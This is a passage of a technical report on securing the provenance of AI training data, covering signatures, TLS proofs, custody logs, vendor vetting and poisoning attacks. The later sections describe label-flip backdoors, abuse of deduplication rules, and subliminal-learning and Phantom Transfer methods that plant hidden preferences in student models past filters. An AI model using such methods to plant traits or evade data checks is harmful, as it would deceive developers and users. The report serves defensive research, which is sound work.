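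### Quantum-resistant signatures

The NSA and its partners tell organisations to use quantum-resistant signatures on data for training, fine-tuning and other post-training. Most older signature methods depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer or a mathematical breakthrough could solve. An attacker could then work out a publisher's secret key from its public key. This would have the same effect as stealing the key, but it would affect every publisher using the method. The attacker could also forge timestamps that rely on that method.

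A publisher can sign old datasets again with a newer method and get a quantum-resistant timestamp for the old signature. The publisher has to do this while the old method is still secure, because once it is broken, nobody can tell whether the old signature is genuine.

The newer signatures are larger but still small compared with a dataset. The largest version of ML-DSA, one of the US standards, produces signatures of about 4.6 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for common elliptic-curve methods. Adding one of these signatures for every dataset in the Harvard archive would take about 1.4 gigabytes, or less than 0.01% of the archive's size.

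### Why a secure connection leaves no proof

Most websites use TLS, the encryption behind the "https" in a web address. At the start of a visit, the server proves its identity with a certificate and agrees on secret keys with the visitor's computer. The server uses those keys to attach a check value to each piece of data it sends, and the visitor's computer uses them to confirm that nobody altered the data on the way.

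This convinces only the visitor, who knows that just one other computer has the keys. The server never signs the page itself, so the visitor could write a fake page and calculate correct check values for it. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) likens a saved TLS session to a screenshot, which its owner could have edited. The server responses in Harvard's packages have the same weakness, so an outsider has to trust Harvard's account of what data.gov sent.

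TLSNotary fixes this by adding a witness to the connection. The downloader and the witness use secure multi-party computation, a method by which two computers calculate a result together without showing each other their secrets. The process has four steps:

1. The downloader contacts the website while the two computers jointly perform the visitor's side of the TLS connection. Neither has the full keys, so the downloader cannot forge a page.
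2. The website sends the page as usual and cannot tell that a witness is involved.
3. The downloader reveals all or part of the page, with a mathematical proof that the revealed text matches what the website sent.
4. If other people will need to check the page later, the witness acts as a notary and signs an attestation about the session.

The witness has to take part during the download, so Harvard could not use TLSNotary to prove where its existing files came from. People who rely on an attestation also have to trust the notary, because a dishonest notary and downloader could invent a session together. They can reduce this risk by requiring attestations from several independent notaries. A developer who can be online during the download can act as the witness without having to trust anyone else.

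TLSNotary also has a faster proxy mode, in which the witness relays and records the encrypted traffic between the downloader and the website. The downloader then proves that the recorded traffic came from a genuine TLS session. According to TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026), an attacker who hijacks the network between the witness and the website could redirect the connection to a fake server. The website also sees the witness's IP address and may block it if it belongs to a data centre.

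A website can still send false information through a properly witnessed connection. IPTF, an Ethereum project on privacy for institutions, describes the resulting record as technically valid but wrong in meaning. If the gardening forum sent a decoy page to a crawler, TLSNotary would prove that the forum had sent it.

### What TLS proofs cost

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) measured how long it took to prove a 2-kilobyte page. On a simulated cable connection, the standard mode took 14.5 seconds and proxy mode took 1.6 seconds. On fibre, the times were 3.6 and 1.0 seconds. Most of the difference comes from about 30 megabytes that the downloader must upload to the witness before each standard session.

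Larger pages need not take longer if the downloader reveals the whole response. In TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), the standard mode then took about 14.5 seconds on cable for responses from 1 to 51 kilobytes. Hiding even one byte raised the time for the largest response to 17.4 seconds. Crawled pages would qualify for the faster method because a public web page contains nothing the downloader needs to hide.

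Even so, proving a whole crawl would take a lot of bandwidth and time. If each of the forum's 10 million posts needed its own session, the standard mode would upload about 300 terabytes to prove perhaps 20 gigabytes of text. On fibre, running the sessions one at a time would take more than a year in standard mode, or nearly four months in proxy mode. Many sessions can run at once, but a developer would probably use TLS proofs only for a few important files.

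The TLSNotary project announced its first beta release in 2026 and says that real applications already use the software. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation lab that develops it, planned version 1.0 for the second half of 2026, according to its *TLSNotary* page. That page also lists support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of TLS, as paused, so TLSNotary cannot prove that a page came from a site that no longer accepts version 1.2. IPTF says that nobody has yet found a way to make such proofs quantum-resistant.

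TLS proofs are mainly used to prove bank balances, payments and identity, and some users find them too slow even for those. TLSNotary reports that Peer, a payment service, recently moved its checks from TLS proofs to secure hardware, cutting the time from about 30 seconds to less than one. Peer's users now have to trust the hardware's maker. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes using TLS proofs to check exchanges between AI agents and outside services, which is closer to AI development but doesn't involve training data.

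### Signed web archives

An archive can sign the pages it saves without needing a witness in the connection. Many archives use WACZ, a file format that packages saved pages with a list of their hashes. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* explains that the archive can sign this package with a website certificate and add a trusted timestamp. A program can then check the package by recomputing the hashes and verifying the signature, certificate and timestamp. This shows who saved the page, with what software and when.

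An anonymous version has only a public key and a signature. A proposal on GitHub would add a trusted timestamp, which would show that the package existed at a given time and had not changed since, but not who made it.

Signed packages also help when an archive itself is dishonest. *The Disintegration Loops* (Michael, 2026) reports that web archives have maliciously altered the pages they display and later changed them back. Someone who had kept the signed package could show what the archive originally saved. But a dishonest archive can also alter a page before signing it, so the signature is reliable only if the archive was honest when it signed.

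Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* describes a way to avoid relying on one archive. When a researcher saves a page, several partner institutions save it at the same time from their own computers, and investigators can compare the copies. If one archive altered its copy, that copy would differ from the others. The method would not detect a website that sent the same decoy to every crawler.

Signing takes little effort with existing software. WS-DL's *Paper Summary* (2026), from a web archiving research group, notes that the crawler Browsertrix can sign pages and display a receipt with the details. However, the signature covers the saved package, not the plain text that a developer extracts for training. Anyone can also unpack the files and repackage them without a signature. The developer therefore has to keep the original package and record which text came from it.

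### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed records attached to photographs, videos and other media, following a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera that supports the standard can record the device and the time, add a hash of the picture, and sign the record. If somebody crops the picture in a compatible editing program, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one. Software that checks the record recomputes the hash, verifies the signatures and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted certificates.

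The NSA and its partners recommend Content Credentials for tracking media but warn that the credentials cannot show whether the content is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a fake picture on a screen, like any other photograph.

Anyone can remove the credentials without a secret key. A screenshot omits them, as does any program that saves a picture without its metadata. The result looks like a picture that never had credentials, so their absence is not evidence of tampering. An attacker could also remove them and sign the picture under another name.

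A developer who accepted only pictures with credentials would have to give up most existing image datasets. LAION-400M, for example, came out in 2021, before C2PA published the first version of its standard in January 2022. For newer pictures, the download program should check the credentials and save the result before it resizes anything, because resizing changes the hash and often removes the credentials.

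## How is custody recorded from collection to the training run?

A signature or credential covers one exact version of a file, and almost every step in preparing training data changes the file. By the time a language model trains on a web page, software has removed the layout, cut repeated passages, turned the words into numbers and joined them to text from other sites, so a chain of custody has to connect all these versions.

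Each program that handles the data writes a record of the time, the hash of what it received, the hash of what it produced, the exact version of its code and settings, and the person or account that started it. If the output hash in one record matches the input hash in the next, nobody altered the data in between. If the hashes differ, the developer knows the data changed between those two steps.

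### Following one page

Suppose Common Crawl saves a thread about tomato blight from the gardening forum, and a developer processes it like the web pages in Dolma 3. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built Dolma 3 and the Olmo 3 models, publishes its data, code and training logs, so outsiders can see much of what it records. The last column of the table draws on *Olmo 3*, on a copy of Dolma 3 on Hugging Face, and on OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader*, the program that feeds data to a model during training.

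| Step | What to record, besides the fields above | Available for web pages in Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Address, server and crawl | Address, date and crawl |
| Text extraction | Name of the extractor | Hash of the text |
| Filtering | Rule and list version behind each removal | Scores and rule results for surviving pages |
| Duplicate removal | Addresses of all merged copies; passages cut | Number of exact copies, size of the near-copy group, passages cut |
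| Mixing | Sampling weights and seed; number of repeats | Topic, quality score and a reconstructed mix |
| Conversion to tokens | Tokenizer version; file, position and length | Lists of token files |
| Training batch | Order of the data; step numbers | Seed, position and dataset fingerprint, saved by the training software |

Common Crawl records collection well. It saves each page together with the server's response. Its example record from a radio station's site includes the address, the time to the second, the server's IP address and two SHA-1 hashes, one for the page alone and one that includes the server's headers. Researchers have made different files that share a SHA-1 hash, so a developer should also compute a SHA-256 hash when the data arrives. Other archives may have no hashes, because ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017), the standard for these files,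 requires the date but not the hashes.

The link between a text and its saved page is often lost during text extraction. Common Crawl also offers extracted text, and the header in its sample of this format has an address, a date and a length but no hash. A developer who starts from that text can't show that it came unaltered from the saved page. Ai2 mostly avoided this by working from saved pages, but it reused text that an earlier project, DCLM, had extracted with the same software. Two versions of one extractor can treat a comment section differently, so the record also needs the version number.

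Ai2's filters then cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. If the tomato thread fails a filter, its record should include the rule that removed it. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a spam rule removed the page or an insider deleted it.

Removing duplicates probably loses more history than any other step. Ai2 cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion by removing exact copies, then to 9.8 billion by removing near copies. If a dozen sites had copied the tomato thread, only one copy would survive, with one address. The Hugging Face copy of the corpus includes a blog post about English health bodies that had three exact duplicates, but its record doesn't include their addresses.

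Ai2 kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near copies. An attacker could exploit this rule by republishing the thread with one sentence changed and waiting for a crawler to save the new page. If the two versions were similar enough, the altered one would replace the original. The record would correctly list the attacker's site, but nothing in it would lead back to the forum.

Ai2 also cut passages of at least 500 bytes that appeared more than once, which removed 14% of the remaining text. A document's text may therefore no longer match its earlier hash, but someone who knows which passages Ai2 cut can repeat the cut and check the result.

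For the final mix, Ai2 sorted web pages by topic and quality, dropped low-scoring ones and repeated some of the best up to seven times, so the record should include the number of copies of each page. The mixes that Ai2 released are reconstructions of what its training runs sampled. They include all the tokens used, according to *Olmo 3*. A log written during the run would still be stronger evidence.

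The next program converts the text to tokens and writes them one after another in long files. MaxText, a training library that can read Ai2's files, treats them as one continuous stream and cuts it into windows of equal length. The example in MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* uses windows of 8,192 tokens. Documents in the Olmo 3 mix average about 1,500 tokens, so a window that size would hold about five, and the tomato thread could begin in one window and end in the next. MaxText's index maps each window to a position in a file, but not to a web address. To preserve the link between a window and its web addresses, the tokenizing program has to save each document's ID with its position and length.

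In the last step, OLMo-core shuffles the windows using a random seed. Each model checkpoint includes the seed, the number of batches processed and a fingerprint of the dataset. Anyone with these values and the same files can recompute the order and find which training steps used the tomato thread.

This step has weak points too. OLMo-core stops if the fingerprint has changed when a run resumes, unless the operator has set an option to ignore the mismatch. If the fingerprint's format version has changed, the program only prints a warning and skips the comparison. It also stores the shuffled order in a file and reuses an existing file with the right name without checking a hash, so someone who can write to that folder could make the run repeat chosen windows.

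### Data inherited from other teams

Much of a corpus reaches the developer through several earlier corpora. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) traces the data behind OLMo 2, the previous generation of models. OLMo 2's web pages came from DCLM-Baseline, which was selected from DCLM-RefinedWeb, a filtered version of the Common Crawl text in DCLM-Pool. The arXiv papers in Dolma 3 came through RedPajama and then Proof-Pile-2, a mathematics collection, but Ai2 collected most of Dolma 3's academic documents itself, as PDFs.

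A long chain of custody matters less for web pages because the starting point is public. According to the documentation for the first Dolma corpus (Ai2, 2023), users can recover the original pages by matching document IDs to Common Crawl's files. They can then extract the text again and compare it with the corpus.

The other sources are harder to check. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* holds only the web pages and scientific PDFs, and links to other repositories for the code, mathematics, arXiv papers and encyclopedia articles. Most of the links don't specify an exact version, so someone rebuilding the corpus after a repository changes would get different files. A team that inherits a dataset should record the hash of the files it received, even if the earlier team kept no records.

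Published training data also lets people trace a model's answer back to possible sources. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) introduced OLMoTrace, which searches an Olmo model's training data for passages that match its answer. A match can lead an investigator to a document and its source, but it doesn't prove that the document caused the answer.

### One hash for a whole corpus

A developer could hash an entire corpus as a single file, but anyone who wanted to check one document would then have to download and hash all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four documents, A to D, the calculation is:

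1. Hash each document to get *h*(A), *h*(B), *h*(C) and *h*(D).
2. Hash the first two results together to get *h*(AB), and the other two to get *h*(CD).
3. Hash *h*(AB) and *h*(CD) together to get the root.

Changing one letter in any document changes the root. To prove that C is in the corpus without showing the checker A, B or D, the developer supplies C, *h*(D) and *h*(AB). The checker hashes C, combines the result with *h*(D) to get *h*(CD), combines that with *h*(AB), and compares the result with the published root.

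Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of documents it can hold but adds one hash to the proof. A proof for *n* documents therefore needs about log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. A billion documents need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. The 9.7 billion web documents left after Ai2's cleaning would need 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes.

The root protects only what the developer hashes. If the tree covers only the text, an insider could change the tomato thread's recorded address without changing the root. Each entry should therefore include the address, date and other fields as well as the text. The developer also needs a separate root for each stage, because the filtered corpus is a different collection from the extracted one. A proof shows only that a document was in the collection with that root. The developer still needs training records to show that the model trained on that collection.

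### Logs that expose rewriting

An insider who alters the corpus could also compute a new root and replace the old one. An append-only log makes the replacement detectable. The log is also a Merkle tree, with one entry for each step in the pipeline. The operator adds entries at the end and signs the log's new root each time.

Suppose an auditor saves the signed root on Monday, when the log has four entries. By Friday the log has six. The operator sends the auditor the combined hash of entries 5 and 6. The auditor hashes Monday's root together with this value, and the result should equal Friday's root. If somebody has rewritten entry 2 since Monday, the result won't match Friday's root.

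The check works only if somebody outside the developer's control has kept Monday's root. Otherwise, an insider with the signing key could rebuild the log from the beginning and sign it again. The developer can prevent this by sending each root, which is only 32 bytes, to an auditor or timestamp authority. Several recipients should compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could show them different logs.

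The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only record so that no single party can alter data unnoticed. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a similar shift in research, from ordinary editable logs to hash-based records, including some designs that store a Merkle root on a blockchain. A blockchain gives many people a copy of the root, but giving copies to a few independent recipients can serve the same purpose.

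### Attestations borrowed from software

A log alone can't show that someone skipped a step. Software developers have a similar problem, since an intruder could release a program without running the security tests. With in-toto, a framework for software supply chains, the project's owner specifies the expected steps, their order and who may perform each one. Each step then produces a signed attestation with the hashes of its inputs and outputs. In a training data pipeline, if an insider sent unfiltered text straight to duplicate removal, verification would fail because the text's hash wouldn't match the output of the filtering step.

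SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what a record of a software build should contain. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists its main fields as the subject, builder, build definition, parameters and dependencies. They adapt quite naturally to data:

| SLSA field | Building a program | Removing duplicates from a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the finished program | Merkle root of the remaining documents |
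| Builder | The build service | The data-processing service |
| Build definition | The build process | The duplicate-removal process and its code version |
| Parameters | Compiler settings | Similarity threshold; rule for which copy to keep |
| Dependencies | Source code and libraries | Merkle root of the input corpus |

Software provenance methods don't fit training data perfectly. A developer can often repeat a software build and get an identical file, but can't repeat last year's visit to a live website. Cleaning steps that use a language model may also produce slightly different text each time. A record for a whole processing run doesn't trace individual documents, so the developer still needs the document-level fields. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) say in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that SLSA largely overlooks where data came from, and they propose in-toto attestations that cover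 dataset versions and sampling rules as well as code, settings and the computing environment.

In their design, a checkpoint in the pipeline examines these attestations and then allows, quarantines or blocks the dataset or model. A file with missing records goes into quarantine with a note of what its supplier would need to provide. This is a position paper, and Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how many attacks the checkpoint would stop or how much work the quarantined files would create.

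Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built a working prototype called Atlas. It hashes everything that enters or leaves a step, and each signed attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so a checker can follow the chain backwards. Atlas stores the attestations in an append-only log. In tests that fine-tuned two fairly small language models, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary and did not try Atlas on a pretraining corpus.

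Developers can also choose other formats. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests putting a dataset's hash in a Content Credential, or listing many files as the "ingredients" of one credential. SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025), a conference talk, describes extending a project for signing finished models so that it also covers datasets. SLSA recommends its own record format but doesn't require it, so even two careful organisations that both follow SLSA could produce records that each other's software can't read.

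### Insiders and separation of duties

An engineer with permission to edit the token files could insert 250 poisoned documents after all the filters have run. The hashes would reveal this if the training program checks them and the engineer can't change them. The NSA and its partners want organisations to verify the database at the start of a training run, abort the run if verification fails, and audit the whole database. They also say that anyone who changes the data should sign the change, and that a lasting change should create a new entry instead of overwriting the old one.

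Access controls can keep any one person from altering the corpus and producing matching records, as long as no administrator holds all the permissions. The account that saves web pages should be able to add files but not replace them. The processing account should be able to read those files and write new ones, and the training account should only be able to read. The team that holds the log's signing key should not be able to edit data, and a second person should approve any decision to ignore a fingerprint mismatch.

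An insider can also change the code. If an engineer adds a line to the extraction program that inserts a false sentence into certain pages, every hash will match, because the altered text is what the program produced. A colleague reviewing the code might notice the line. Another team could also reprocess some of the saved pages with a trusted version of the program and compare the hashes.

Suppose the corpus has 10,000 files and the second team reprocesses 100 of them at random. If the insider has altered one document in each of 250 files, the chance of finding at least one is

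1 − (1 − 250/10,000)^100 ≈ 92%.

If all 250 documents are in one file, the chance falls to 1%. This comparison is much easier than reading a sample of forum posts because the team doesn't have to recognise poisoned text, but it does need a program that gives the same output every time. Ai2's *verify tokenization* describes a similar comparison for checking changes to the code that prepares post-training data. Ai2 removes details that differ between runs, such as timestamps, then hashes each output from the old and new code.

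Atlas uses trusted hardware to protect against insiders at a cloud provider. The hardware isolates a program from the machine's administrators and signs a statement identifying the code that is running. This wouldn't help if the approved code were malicious. Graphics chips and other AI accelerators do most of the computation in training, but Spoczynski and colleagues say it is still difficult to support such statements on them.

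### When the first entry is false

All these records can be accurate even if the document is poisoned. If the false advice was already in the tomato thread when Common Crawl saved it, the fetch record contains the hash of the poisoned page, and every later record correctly describes what happened to that page. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* makes the broader point that an attestation should count as proof only of the properties it covers. Proofs that a training run used certain data have the same limitation, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls such verification "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

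The first entry can also be forged. An insider could write a fake page, label it with the forum's address and put it in storage before anyone computes a hash. If the page supposedly came from Common Crawl, someone else can check the public archive and see that it isn't there, but a developer's own crawl has no public copy to check. A second crawler run by a different team would make forgery harder, as would the outside witnesses described earlier.

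With a good log, an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to insert the poison before the first hash, usually at the source, where moderators and source lists may stop it. If someone later recognises the false advice, the log shows which crawl brought it in and what else came from the same forum. But custody records shouldn't count as evidence that the forum deserved approval.

### Storage, deletion and merged copies

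Keeping the text from every stage would be expensive. The web documents in Dolma 3 take up 36.5 terabytes after cleaning. Also keeping the 38.7 billion documents that passed the filters would take about another 145 terabytes, if they had the same average length. A developer can instead keep the original pages, the code and the settings, and recreate the text from an earlier stage when needed, provided each step always gives the same output.

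The records themselves are much smaller. The time, operator and code version are the same for every document in a batch, so the developer needs to store them only once per batch. The remaining fields, at 100 bytes per document, would take about 1 terabyte for 9.7 billion documents. A complete Merkle tree would add 0.6 terabytes. Common Crawl's files keep their pages in a fixed order, so the developer could record which filter removed each page using one byte per page, or about 0.25 terabytes. Recording the origins of the 28.9 billion merged copies, at 40 bytes each, would take another 1.2 terabytes. The total is about 3 terabytes, or 8% of the size of the cleaned text.

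Deletion is awkward because an append-only log is supposed to keep everything. The NSA and its partners recommend append-only storage "where feasible" but accept that organisations may need to delete old material. Privacy law can also require a developer to erase someone's personal details. The usual solution is to keep the text and addresses in ordinary storage and put only hashes in the log. The developer can then delete the text and add an entry recording the deletion, and the old Merkle root stays valid.

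A hash of the text alone can still reveal what a short text said. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds to find the one that matches. To prevent this, the developer should add a long random value to each document before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text. Nobody can then check what the document contained, so if the developer is removing it because it is poisoned, a restricted copy is worth keeping for investigators where the law allows.

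Merging copies of a text makes deletion harder. Suppose the forum's owner asks for the tomato thread to be removed, but the surviving copy has another site's address. A search for the forum will find nothing unless the developer has kept the full list of origins. The same list helps when one of the origins turns out to be hostile, but a match shouldn't trigger automatic deletion. The Pravda network republishes other people's articles, so a rule that removed every text found on its sites would also remove the originals. The developer should record when a crawler first saw each copy and have somebody review the group. The earliest date doesn't prove who wrote the text, because a crawler may have reached the copy before the original.

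## How are vendors, annotators and data-generating models vetted?

Much of the data used in post-training comes from companies that sell it, contractors who write or rate it, and other models that generate it. This data has no web address, so a developer can't look up who owns the domain. An allowlist entry has to name a company, a person or a model version instead. Sherman calls this approach "Know Your Supplier" and wants developers to make sure their vendors apply the same security controls as the developers do.

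### Who is using the account?

Companies that supply human labels often recruit online. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, asks new workers for an address, a phone number, tax details and photo identification. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts that have already passed these checks. Work on accounts registered in Europe or North America pays more, so workers elsewhere buy these accounts, or do the work for the account's owner and split the pay. One worker in Kenya said a Canadian owner gave him half. Workers hide their location with a residential proxy, which sends their traffic through a home internet connection in the country where the account is registered.

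AlgorithmWatch's reporters approached account sellers under false names. One seller began opening an Outlier account with the reporters' Spanish phone number, but the reporters stopped when the platform asked for photo identification. Another took $100 for an account and never delivered it, so the sellers' claims about how many accounts they trade are not very reliable. Outlier told the reporters that it verifies every contributor's identity and watches for suspicious behaviour. It probably does catch some traded accounts, since the manager of one team complained that it had blocked 40 of his.

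Most of these workers seem to want better wages and have no interest in sabotage. But an attacker could use the same market to collect accounts in many names, and a developer that thinks 20 people rated its data might be relying on one person. The vendor therefore has to check identity during the work as well as at sign-up, for example by asking for a live photograph at random times.

Closer monitoring can lead to privacy complaints. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in four European countries in October 2026 that Outlier illegally monitors more than 900,000 freelancers, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. Scale AI called the complaints unfounded. It said workers consent to its checks and choose whether to turn on a tool that records screen activity on certain projects.

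Entry tests do not replace identity checks. Mercor, another large supplier, says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes how an AI avatar assesses them in video interviews. Such an interview may show that an applicant knows chemistry, but not whether they will rate answers honestly or do the work themselves.

### What a vendor can promise

The NSA and its partners want dataset and model providers to certify formally that their data is free from compromise, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2025), lists related measures, such as a purchasing policy that requires provenance checks and digital signatures for every outside dataset.

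No vendor can honestly guarantee that a large dataset contains no poison, because a careful reviewer would usually miss 250 bad items among millions. A vendor can make promises about things it knows or controls, such as who did the work, whether they could use AI, which subcontractors handled the files, and how quickly it will report a break-in. The buyer should also get the right to inspect the records behind these promises. If a promise is false, the contract may entitle the buyer to compensation, but the model will already have been trained on the data.

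The vendor should list every subcontractor with the batches it handled, so that a problem at one firm casts doubt only on that firm's batches. The trade in annotator accounts adds subcontractors that even the vendor doesn't know about.

A vendor's own security matters too. In 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting software to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). Both articles describe stolen information, not altered training data, but an intruder who can copy a vendor's files may also be able to edit them. The vendor should therefore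 sign each batch when it is finished, using a key kept on another system.

The instructions given to annotators need the same protection. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI left project documents open to anyone with the link, and that outsiders could edit some of them. An attacker who changed a rating guide could cause hundreds of honest annotators to give wrong ratings.

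### Contractors who used AI to train AI

The clearest recent case of misconduct is the use of AI by contractors hired to write and rate answers for OpenAI's models. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. The projects can involve more than ten thousand people, and contractors are banned from using AI for the work. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using it, and one shared what appeared to be their own termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, confirmed that its contracts ban AI use and that it removes anyone it catches.

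Some contractors review other contractors' work for signs of AI use. They are instructed not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell a suspected contractor which signs they noticed, since that would make later cheating harder to spot.

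Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training and at other times chose at random. The contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. All the contractors spoke anonymously, so the reporting shows that such misconduct happens but not how common it is.

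A dismissed contractor's earlier labels stay in the data. To find them, the developer needs each label to include the contractor's and reviewer's identifiers, the time it was made, the seconds spent on it and the version of the instructions. The vendor can keep the workers' names and give the developer only the identifiers. If each worker's identifier stays the same across projects, the developer can remove or recheck everything a dismissed contractor did.

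### Several ratings for each answer

In the usual rating task, a person sees two answers and marks the better one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers the most realistic attacker to be an annotator who can change this choice but not the answers. Estimates vary on how many choices an attacker would have to change. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons may need a great many. It also cites an attack that flips a small, carefully chosen set. In an experiment cited in *SAFER* (2025), poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to plant a backdoor.

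Many developers would expect duplicate labelling, in which several people rate the same item, to solve this. Suppose three people compare each pair of answers, the majority decides, and 1% of annotators are hostile. If honest annotators always agreed, the hostile ones could change a result only when at least two of them rated the same pair. The chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

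or 30 results in 100,000, compared with 1,000 if one person rated each pair.

But honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better. If each of them picks the better answer 80% of the time, hostile annotators add about 780 wrong results per 100,000 with majority voting, compared with 800 with single ratings. Majority voting barely helps because one hostile vote decides the result whenever the two honest annotators disagree.

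Duplicate labelling is still useful for finding bad annotators. With the same numbers, two honest people agree 68% of the time, while someone who always picks the worse answer agrees with an honest colleague only 20% of the time, a difference that is obvious after a few dozen items. An attacker who lies only about one company, on 2% of the items, would agree with colleagues 67% of the time and would probably escape notice. The vendor can look for such an attacker by comparing agreement on each topic. It should also keep labelling and reviewing as separate jobs, as China's rules require.

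### Keeping new deliveries separate

A developer can quarantine each delivery in storage that the training programs cannot read. Staff check the signature and hashes, then compare the batch with earlier ones. A sudden fall in the time spent per item could mean that workers have started using a chatbot. Staff can also re-rate a random sample without seeing the vendor's ratings.

The next test is to fine-tune a small model twice, once with the new batch mixed into the existing data and once without it. Training on the batch alone could mislead, because the backdoor in the *Homeopathic Learning* experiments appeared only after the team added clean data. Holding the batch for a few weeks gives the vendor time to report a dismissal or a break-in. Developers in a hurry will be tempted to skip the wait, so someone outside the project should have to approve the batch's release.

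### What to record about a generating model

When a contractor pastes in a chatbot's answers, data that was supposed to be written by a person is written by a model, and there is no record of which one. Developers also use models deliberately to generate a lot of training data. Suppose GardenLab uses a model to write 50,000 questions and answers about vegetables. A buyer would need to know the following:

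| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, exact version and, if available, the hash of its parameters | An online service can change the model behind a name |
| Ancestry | Its base model, later fine-tuning, and any models whose output it learned from | It may have inherited a fault |
| System prompt | The full standing instructions given to the model | One hidden instruction can affect every answer |
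| User prompts | Where the questions came from and who rewrote them | Questions can carry poison as well as answers |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the choice of words is), other settings and random seed | They affect the output, and another team needs them to repeat the run |
| Filters | Rules, any judging model, and the rejected answers or their hashes | They show what somebody removed |
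| Operator | Who ran the model, where and when | Somebody has to answer for the other fields |

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction, yet it becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

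The effect generally depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, the pretrained model both were made from. It almost vanished when researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). One proposed explanation is that each base model has accidental links between unrelated words and numbers. The instruction about cats would then slightly change which numbers the teacher tends to produce, and a student with the same links would shift towards favouring cats as it learned to imitate those numbers.

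Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged, but disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It was strongest with medium-sized add-ons. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. A developer who tests a model under a different system prompt could therefore miss the trait.

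The random seed used to generate the numbers also mattered much more than the training seed, so the generation seed is well worth recording. The effect appears reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation holds for them because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

*Phantom Transfer* describes an attack that works even when a developer chooses a generator from a different model family. That choice would prevent subliminal learning if such learning always required a shared base model.

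### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues began with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 prompts for training assistants. They had two teacher models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answer the prompts briefly. They also used a system prompt to tell the teacher to love one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer matching any of about 100 patterns related to the target, such as "Parliament" for the UK. GPT-5.1-mini rated each remaining answer three times, and the team dropped the answer if any rating showed even slight favour towards the target.

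The surviving answers look harmless. In the pro-UK set, for example, Gemma answered a request to explain what an API is with "A software intermediary." The team trained four students on the answers: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They then asked each student 50 versions of "Name your favourite …" and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the special system prompt almost never named it. Nearly all the poisoned combinations worked, even across model families, although GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin set. In later tests with three more students, the rates ranged from 6% to 96%.

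Eleven data-level defences failed to stop the attack consistently. The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on Gemma's data. An "informed" defence used details of the attack or compared the data with a clean version.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
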